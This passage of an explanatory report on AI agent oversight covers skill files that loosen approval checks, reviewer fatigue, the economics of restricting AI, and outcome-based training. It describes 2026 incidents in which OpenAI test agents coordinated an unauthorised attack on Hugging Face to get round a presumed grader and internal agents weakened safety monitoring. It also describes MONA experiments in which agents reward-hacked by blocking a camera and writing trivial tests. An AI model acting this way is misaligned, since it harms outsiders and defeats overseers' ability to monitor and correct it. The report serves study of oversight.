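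About 88,000 skills, or 5.8 percent, contained at least one line that loosens oversight. In a hand-labelled sample of these lines, 70.1 percent applied unconditionally. The rest applied only in particular circumstances, such as during automated testing or after a user had given permission. Instructions that add oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9 percent of skills.

Loosening instructions were more common where mistakes can do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell code, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one. These skills didn't contain more instructions to be careful. Sanko and Tian think most of the loosening instructions were written for convenience rather than as attacks, and suggest that people write them where waiting for approval is most tedious.

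Copying spreads these instructions to people who never chose them. Among skills with instructions that loosen oversight, 2.4 percent of the groups of near-identical skills accounted for half of all copies. People who adapted a skill left its instructions about oversight unchanged 93 percent of the time. A firm may therefore require approvals in its own policy and then install a skill whose author chose not to require them.

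The study measures what skills contain and does not test what agents do after reading them. A skill can cancel a check that exists only because an instruction asks for it, but not one that the surrounding software enforces, such as Claude Code's classifier. The counts also depend on an automatic detector with moderate accuracy and a list of phrases that missed many relevant lines, so the true number of loosening instructions is probably higher.

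The concentration makes the problem easier to fix, because editing the 100 groups with the most loosening would reach almost a quarter of the affected copies. Sanko and Tian suggest two steps that would slow agents little: authors should limit each exception to the situation that needs it, and vendors should warn users about unconditional exceptions at installation.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

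Anthropic responded to inattentive reviewers by replacing most of their decisions with a classifier. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi start from the same problem but want developers and employers to support the reviewers instead. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

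The argument begins with the user, who wants the job finished but is also supposed to stop it when something looks wrong. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can study them. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgement, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis when the one dangerous request arrives. Over time, someone who no longer does the work also loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

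Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on user approval. If tired users approve anything that reads fluently, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder.

The evidence for the short-term part of this argument is good. The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers is what Mitchell and colleagues would predict, but it happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. The claim that skills decay over months rests largely on studies of other uses of AI and on people's own reports. The feedback loop is plausible but has not been observed, and nobody has yet shown that reviewers of coding agents get steadily worse.

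Their proposals ask something of both developers and employers:

- Developers would add friction at important decisions, such as having users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- Agents would finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch, instead of asking about each step.
- Employers would plant known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers notice them, and give a break or more training to those who don't.
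- Reviewers would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.
- The person who approves an agent's work would not be someone who benefits from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan of many steps and takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also doubt that better tools will solve the problem, because explanations help only if someone has the energy to read them. They do recommend automatic checks for properties that need no human judgement.

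Auto mode illustrates both sides of this disagreement. It catches far more than tired people do and requires less of their attention. But Bainbridge's irony applies especially when auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks, because the session may be in trouble and the user may not have followed it for hours.

Competition would make some of these proposals harder to sustain than others. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, so a developer that builds in friction could lose customers to one that doesn't. Breaks, rotation and planted errors take up working time, but an employer can introduce them whichever agent it buys, so a rival vendor can't win customers by leaving them out.

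Batch review might save money. In the earlier example, forty approvals during a library update cost 30 dollars. If the engineer instead spent ten minutes reading all the changes at once, the review would cost 15 dollars and interrupt the work only once. Irreversible actions would still need a prompt, because the review would come too late to stop them. Anthropic measured these at 0.8 percent of actions across its customers' agents. At that rate, jobs with forty actions would produce about one such prompt for every three jobs. Engineers may or may not read such rare prompts carefully, but a firm could find out by planting a few false ones and counting how many its engineers refuse.

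## The agent incidents of 2026 and how buyers and developers responded

Vendors loosened their approval requirements in a summer when agents were doing serious damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. This and other incidents brought OpenAI a lawsuit, several investigations and slower releases. One series of surveys suggests that business customers became more cautious within weeks. If that is right, developers have a commercial reason to withhold autonomy as well as to grant it.

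### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent works alone and proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some tasks were accidentally impossible, and that agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Around 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on another company, Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the flags, but they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, and they wanted to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set it up.

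OpenAI relied on isolation, which also limits how agents can be used, rather than on people approving individual actions. The isolation did not fully contain the agents, and some of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

Reviewing everything the agents posted would have been impractical. They posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and at 30 seconds each, one person would have needed 583 hours to read them. Spot checks would have taken far less time, and anyone who had read a handful would have known that something was wrong. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over.

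METR's account is the most independent one available, but it has limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. AI agents did much of the reading, and the researchers describe them as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which gives some idea of what it costs to reconstruct such an incident.

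In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The political harm to OpenAI was out of proportion to the direct effects, and the three-month silence probably made it worse.

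More cases came out in October. Fortune counted 19 that OpenAI had published by the middle of the month, most of them from May or June. OpenAI then disclosed that agents working inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought harmless over-persistence might be the cause but had no satisfying explanation. These later cases bear more directly on products such as Auto-review and auto mode, in which software replaces the human check, because an automatic reviewer is much less useful if the agent can switch it off.

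### Who pays when an agent harms an outsider

Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had no say in how closely OpenAI watched its agents. Lawsuits and regulation can make a developer bear some of the harm its agents do to outsiders.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's main allegations are that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he considers a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking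 risks*. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the complaint refers to 80 known incidents, compared with the 19 that Fortune counted a month earlier.

These are allegations, and the case had only just begun. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

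Other states had acted earlier. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General said the company had managed a security test so badly that its model attacked another company's network. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

In the earlier review-cost example, liability would change a developer's decision only if it expected to pay for more than two thirds of the harm to outsiders. An unreviewed action causes expected harm of 0.3, half of which falls on outsiders, and a firm that never pays for that half reviews nothing. If the firm expects to pay a share p of the outsiders' harm, its expected cost per unreviewed action is 0.15 + 0.15p. Review is worthwhile for the firm only when that exceeds 0.25, which requires p to be above two thirds,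 so a small chance of a lawsuit would not change its behaviour.

Making a company give up its profits has a similar weakness as a deterrent. If a practice earns a company 90 million dollars and a court takes that money away one time in three, the company still keeps 60 million on average. Legal fees, bad publicity and court-ordered changes also hurt the company, and they may matter more than the lost profits if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was.

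The suit could also make disclosure riskier for companies. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report about agents disabling their monitoring, and a later OpenAI paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. A laboratory that had the same problems but said nothing about them would have given a prosecutor less to quote. METR saw the same danger in its own work, and writes that it was conscious it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The deception claim also gives companies a reason to promise less about safety, since doing so can reduce their exposure. The nuisance claim is harder to avoid that way because it concerns what the company did.

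### OpenAI slowed its models but not its product

In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and by then it had shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Delays are expensive when rivals keep releasing models, but OpenAI has not said how much it has lost.

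In the same month that OpenAI promised to slow down, it made Auto-review easier to turn on in Codex, the agent it sells, and retired Codex's policy of asking before every change. OpenAI may have seen no contradiction, because the attack came from a test of hacking ability that ran tens of thousands of agents, and a customer's agent fixing a web page presents a different risk. Still, the incident raised the cost of developing models without making OpenAI's customers approve more of what their agents do.

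### Fewer firms plan to let agents work on live systems unreviewed

The clearest sign of caution among buyers comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys people who work on AI at companies. It asks whether their company would let an agent change code or systems in production (the live systems that customers and staff depend on) with only an automated evaluation as a check. Respondents can say that they already allow this for low-risk agents, are working towards it within twelve months, or rule it out for the foreseeable future.

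Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed agents to make production changes or were building towards it fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 percent.

The drop from July to August is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. Of the 140 August respondents, 16 percent worked at companies without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The July survey had 108 respondents. If the same proportion had agents, the July figure is based on about 91 people, and the drop was between 6 and 32 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The drop would exceed sampling error even if only 26 of the July respondents had agents.

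An earlier survey makes it less likely that July was a fluke. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 respondents in June, and its percentages include companies without agents. On the same basis, the answers compare as follows:

| Production changes without human review | June (157 respondents) | August (140 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow them for low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
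| Building towards them within twelve months | 33% | 20% |
| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The total of the first two rows fell from 66 to 47 percent, again a drop of 19 points (June's figures are rounded). Most of the drop was in the share of companies building towards unreviewed changes, which fell by 13 points, more than sampling error would explain. The share that already allow them fell by 7 points, which is within sampling error. More companies seem to have put off removing human review than to have brought it back.

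The margins of error assume random samples, but the July and August respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to respond. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44 percent of respondents in July to 53 percent in August. This should have raised the August figure, because decision-makers were more willing than others to do without review. Among decision-makers alone, the share willing to do without it fell from 88 to 61 percent.

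The share of surveyed companies using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August survey probably reached a rather different set of companies, which may also explain some of the apparent retreat from autonomy. If the rise is even partly real, it suggests that the attack on Hugging Face did not drive business customers away from OpenAI.

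VentureBeat doesn't know why companies became more cautious. The attack is a plausible reason, since OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Companies' own failures are another possible reason. In August, 61 percent of respondents whose companies test agents before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year.

In the July results, however, companies that had experienced such failures were moving faster than others to take people out of deployment decisions, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a consultancy's summary of that survey. These companies also trusted automated evaluation less, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. A likely explanation is that companies that use agents heavily have more failures and also more to gain from removing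 review. That would produce the pattern even if every failure made the company affected a little more careful.

### Whether the caution will last

If buyers punish excess autonomy, developers also face commercial pressure to limit it, and keeping a human check may win them customers. Some evidence supports this. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), another VentureBeat article, reports that the median company runs agents on three platforms at once, partly because it doesn't trust any one vendor's security and permission controls. Companies want to impose their own controls. Splunk's *How to Build an Agent Evaluation Framework for Production AI* cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that 40 percent of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027. But Splunk sells monitoring software, and the forecast doesn't show that any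 developer has lost sales.

There is little direct evidence of lost customers, higher insurance premiums or stricter contracts. Customers who wanted to leave would also need time. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October survey in which 47 percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Of these, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and 36 percent needed more than a month. A buyer alarmed in July might therefore still have been using the same model in the autumn. The work of switching protects careless developers for a while, as well as cautious ones whose customers would prefer fewer approvals.

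The retreat could also be brief. On 14 August, the same month that VentureBeat found companies more reluctant, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. The share of respondents who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability hardly changed, from 31 percent in July to 30 percent in August. In October, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 62 percent of IT professionals in another survey used agents to diagnose outages, although 56 percent could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Buyers who can't measure quality will find it hard to reward the vendor whose agents make fewer mistakes.

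Surveys by other organisations ask different questions, so they can't confirm the drop. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), published on 12 August, found that 61 percent of business leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. In the same survey, 75 percent agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services. Only 6 percent of those leaders fully trusted agents with core business processes. Caution about important systems was therefore normal well before the attack, and the high figures of June and July 2026 may have been the exception.

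The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because auto mode and VentureBeat's question concern different checks. Auto mode removes approvals while an agent is working, whereas VentureBeat asked about the check before a change goes live, which Anthropic still advises people to make themselves when the stakes are high. A company can sensibly let an agent run a hundred commands unsupervised and have an engineer review the result before release. Different people also make the two decisions. Anthropic's new default excluded Enterprise customers, so the companies most like VentureBeat's respondents kept the stricter setting unless an administrator changed it.

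On this view, the pressure to drop step-by-step approvals survived the incidents, while support for a human check before release grew, at least for a month. A developer that insisted on the release check would lose little business among the 42 percent of agent-using companies that plan to keep it anyway, but could lose some among the 32 percent that already skip it for some changes. The obvious commercial answer is to let each customer turn the check on or off, which is also what Plumb's respondents want. But each customer would decide based on its own interests, and an outsider in Hugging Face's position would still have no say.

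## RAND's estimate of an economy that allows only assistive AI

A government could protect outsiders by limiting AI to assisting people, even if developers and their customers preferred otherwise. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates what that would cost an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045 by comparing two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI can replace any worker or researcher, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

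Sytsma wanted to quantify a dispute in which Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools. Sytsma presents the two worlds as bounds rather than forecasts. RAND doesn't sell agents. The work's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for their concern about AI risk.

### How AI enters the model

Output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and labour. In Tool World, only people supply labour (L):

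Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

In Agent World, N agents add to it:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

Here ω is the number of workers that one agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. Suppose there are as many agents as workers. If each agent does one person's work, effective labour doubles and output rises by 57 percent before the economy adds any capital. If each does the work of ten people, output is 4.8 times as large as without agents.

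In Sytsma's model, the number of agents depends on computing power. The economy invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output in computing hardware, which gets 15 percent cheaper each year. Each unit of computing power supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents. From some date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents per unit, which represents agents helping to create more agents. By 2045, this effect multiplies the number of agents per unit by 1.4 at its weakest and 26 at its strongest.

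AI also affects growth through research. Technology improves faster when more researchers work on it, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, so total research still depends on how many people do it. In Agent World, agents are researchers too, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people. Population growth therefore limits both production and research in Tool World, while the main limit in Agent World is computing power.

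Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain parameters. The number of agents per unit of computing power affected the results most, and the rate of investment in computing was also among the most important parameters. There is no direct evidence for the number of agents per unit, so its range spans a factor of a thousand.

### A few extreme runs raise the average

| Annual growth, 2025–2045 | Tool World | Agent World | Difference |
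|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| Median | 2.0% | 4.6% | 2.6 points |

Tool World finished ahead in about 2 percent of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents were scarce and not much more productive than people.

Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as "nearly four times larger" in one place, three times in others and 3.6 times in the main results. Compounding the mean growth rates over 20 years gives a smaller ratio than any of these, about 2.1 ((1.058/1.020)^20), and the median rates give about 1.65.

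The 3.6 figure is higher because it averages the size of the economy across runs, and in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. Suppose Agent World is 1.65 times as large as Tool World in 95 of 100 runs and 40 times as large in the other five. The average is then about 3.6, although no run has a ratio close to that. The 1.65 figure better describes a typical run, and it still means that a country that allowed only tools would produce about 40 percent less in 2045 than it could have.

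### Tool World gets little from its tools

By 2045 Tool World is only 3 percent richer than an economy with no AI. One reason is that its tools help only researchers, because AI enters Tool World's production equation only through technology. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent in a range of occupations, but uses them only to set the boost to research. If every worker became just 14 percent more productive, output in the production equation would immediately rise by 9 percent. The real effect would be positive but smaller, because those estimates cover particular tasks.

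Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra growth, 0.2 points a year, is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical about AI's effects. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he expects AI to do about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years and to raise GDP by about 1 percent. Agent World's growth is close to the 5 percent a year that Jack Clark of Anthropic has called plausible. The RAND comparison therefore comes close to comparing a sceptic's forecast for AI with an enthusiast's and attributing the whole difference to autonomy.

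Sytsma calls the growth gap "unsurprising" because human population limits Tool World by definition. Agent World also has no misaligned agents, mass unemployment or political backlash. All these assumptions widen the gap. The model also omits things that could make the gap larger, such as breakthroughs that make agents far more productive than it allows.

### A ban costs much more than an approval step

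Sytsma defines Tool World as one where AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace people fully. "Never allowed" would be a limit on use, while "never able" could result from a limit on training. The model assigns the same cost to both, so it can't be used to determine which is cheaper.

It also leaves out the arrangement that most firms are considering, in which agents do the work and people check it. The production equation allows a rough estimate of what that would cost. If capital and technology are the same in both worlds, Agent World needs 2.16 times as much effective labour to produce 1.65 times as much. Agents then do as much work as 1.16 human workforces. With the Perplexity study's average of 269 minutes of human work per task, and either its 10 minutes of oversight or a full hour, the results are:

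| Rule | Share of the human workforce needed for checking | Output relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no checks | 0% | 1.65 |
| 10 minutes of checking per task | 4% | 1.63 |
| An hour of checking per task | 26% | 1.52 |
| No agents | 0% | 1.00 |

Even an hour of checking per task would use up only a fifth of the gain from agents, whereas banning them would lose all of it. The estimate leaves out the time agents spend waiting and assumes that the whole economy resembles Perplexity's office tasks. But even if it is far off, checking would still lose much less of the gain than a ban.

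Checks would cost far more in the extreme runs. If each task took an hour to check, agents could do at most 4.5 times the work of the human workforce, even if everyone spent all day checking. Growth would again depend on population, and the enormous economies that raise RAND's average would disappear.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around this limit in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect firms to leave more of agents' work unchecked, because automation keeps getting cheaper while checking still takes human time, and outsiders bear much of the risk. Fewer people may also be able to check the work, since people learn to judge it by doing the junior jobs that agents take over.

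*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) isolates the effect of restricting AI's use better than RAND's estimate does, because its AI has the same knowledge whether or not it may act. People in the model attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. An autonomous AI can attempt problems itself or help with those passed on, while a restricted one can only give advice. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because the restriction leaves some computing power idle.

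However, the least knowledgeable workers earn more when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable workers earn less, because they lose a cheap source of routine work and may have to compete with AI as advisers. Workers who have no interest in AI safety could therefore support the restriction.

### Growth when some tasks still need people

In RAND's Agent World, an agent can take over any job. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that tasks depend on one another, so the slowest ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. They estimate that even infinite productivity on cognitive tasks that make up a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth.

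Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its present trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Recent progress in AI makes the slow case harder to believe for office work. But weak links are the last tasks to be automated, and their examples are rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten.

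The same paper contains the nearest historical equivalent of Tool World. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, or about 1 percentage point a year. At that rate, an economy without the freeze would be about 22 percent larger after 20 years than one with it, compared with 65 percent in RAND's typical run. The yearly loss would probably start out smaller, because it builds up over time.

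The evidence for the 87 percent figure is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Forecasters also expect less growth than in RAND's Agent World. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with standard forecasts of 1.7 to 2.0 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey in February 2026, so the answers predate most of that year's progress.

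### How much safety would justify the restriction

Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth a total of 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP over the 20 years to make up for its lower output. That is 10 to 23 percent of Tool World's output over the period, which is worth about 12 times 2025 GDP when future output is discounted at 8 percent a year.

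The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the rare runs in which agents bring enormous wealth. If the growth gap continues indefinitely after 2045, the range rises to 2.4–7.7 times GDP.

These amounts are small compared with the value economists put on human lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a typical American figure of about $10 million per life. US GDP is roughly $90,000 per person, so 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP is $108,000 to $252,000 per person. On that valuation, Tool World would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

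Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. In the table, the figures for 10 percent growth and infinite income are Jones's, and the 5.8 percent column comes from applying the same formula to Agent World's mean growth rate.

| γ | 5.8% growth | 10% growth | Infinite income at once |
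|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 21% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the extreme runs in RAND's average hardly affect the decision, because even infinite income justifies only a small risk. Longer lives affect it much more: if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent for a γ of 2 and 26.5 percent for a γ of 3. But a ban on agents might not prevent those medical gains. Sytsma cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues that controllable tools could deliver transformative advances in health care.

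A temporary restriction would cost less than a permanent one. Sytsma estimates that letting agents start to multiply one year earlier is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run. The calculation moves all later growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same shift would be worth about 20 percent of a year's GDP in an economy growing at 2 percent without agents, so agents account for roughly 40 of the 60 percentage points.

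*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to think that a restriction would cost the least in its early years. Large gains arrive only once machines have taken over nearly all of the economy's weak links, whereas an attacker can do great harm by using AI to break just one, such as the financial system.

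## What developers give up when they limit what a model is trained to pursue

RAND's estimate combines limits on training with limits on use. Nobody has measured what developers give up by limiting training alone, because no leading developer is known to have abandoned outcome-based reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from comparing models before and after such training, and from milder limits that developers have tested or adopted.

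### What training on outcomes adds

In the best-known comparison, from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned by predicting text and trained it further on problems whose answers a program could check. The program rewarded correct final answers and a required layout. The model, called R1-Zero, saw no worked solutions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent with one attempt per problem. It reached 86.7 percent when its most common answer across many attempts was counted. The model also began to write longer reasoning and recheck its own steps, though nobody had programmed it to.

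DeepSeek then built R1, a version for general use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares it with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model at the time:

| Test (percent correct, one attempt) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | 43.2 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
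| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 |

R1 also learned from written examples, so outcome rewards account for only part of the difference. Still, a developer who hadn't used outcome rewards in 2025 would have had a much weaker product for mathematics and programming.

A developer can also obtain such skills through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written output of a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, against 47.0 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by rewarding outcomes. A company could refuse to reward outcomes and lose little in mathematics, provided that some rival does reward them and its output is available to copy. But the distilled model may also pick up the stronger model's undesirable behaviors,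 in which case refusing to reward outcomes improves safety less than it appears to.

### Paying for extra attempts instead

Training on outcomes may mostly make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained on outcomes did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts.

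In another of their experiments, training made a model more consistent but less varied. The share of practice problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 especially hard problems and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

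*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that outcome rewards can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. A model learns nothing from an outcome reward on a problem it never solves. If it practises on easier problems first, it may sometimes solve the harder ones and can then learn from those successes.

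Yue and colleagues suggest that more training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Their models were small and gave one answer per problem, so the study is weak evidence about an agent that runs commands for hours and learns from the results. AlphaGo went well beyond the human games it learned from, though Go has a perfect scoring rule.

Where the finding holds, a developer could skip the training and let customers pay for extra attempts. If every practice problem had been equally hard for Yue and colleagues' base model, it would have solved 1 − 0.739² = 45 percent of them in two attempts, more than the trained model solved in one attempt. But real problems differ in difficulty, and a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again, so beating the trained model would take more than two attempts.

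Suppose a model trained on outcomes fixes a certain kind of bug in 40 percent of attempts, and a model without that training fixes it in 5 percent. The first needs an average of 2.5 attempts per success, and the second needs 20. Each attempt costs $0.50 to run. If an engineer has to check each attempt, that takes five minutes and adds $7.50 at the rate used earlier.

| | Average attempts per success | Cost with free automatic tests | Cost if an engineer checks each attempt |
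|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 2.5 | $1.25 | $20 |
| Not trained on outcomes | 20 | $10 | $160 |

The missing training costs the customer less than $9 per bug when there are automatic tests, which many firms could tolerate. Without tests, it costs $140 and takes nearly an hour and a half more of an engineer's time, so the engineer might as well fix the bug by hand.

The tests also have to be accurate. If they pass every good fix and 5 percent of bad ones, about 7 percent of the fixes accepted from the trained model are bad. For the untrained model it is 49 percent, because that model produces far more bad fixes for each good one. A majority vote among the attempts avoids the need for tests, but it works only when the right answer is the most common one, which is unlikely at a 5 percent success rate.

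Extra attempts also don't help with actions that can't be undone. A coding agent can try twenty fixes in separate copies of a project and keep the best one, but a purchasing agent can't do the same with orders.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer understands

A developer could keep reinforcement learning but stop rewarding distant outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, developed at Google DeepMind.

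In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows. Training makes an action more likely according to

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this sum with

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's judgement, made before anyone sees the result, of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer who sees why each step makes sense. If a step helps the agent collect undeserved reward ten steps later, that reward never counts in the step's favour.

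In one of the three test environments, a simulated agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the honest route takes 5 moves, it earns 0.95 points. If the trick takes 15, it earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and earns no approval from an overseer who sees no use in it.

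The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In the programming task, the model wrote tests from a problem description and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

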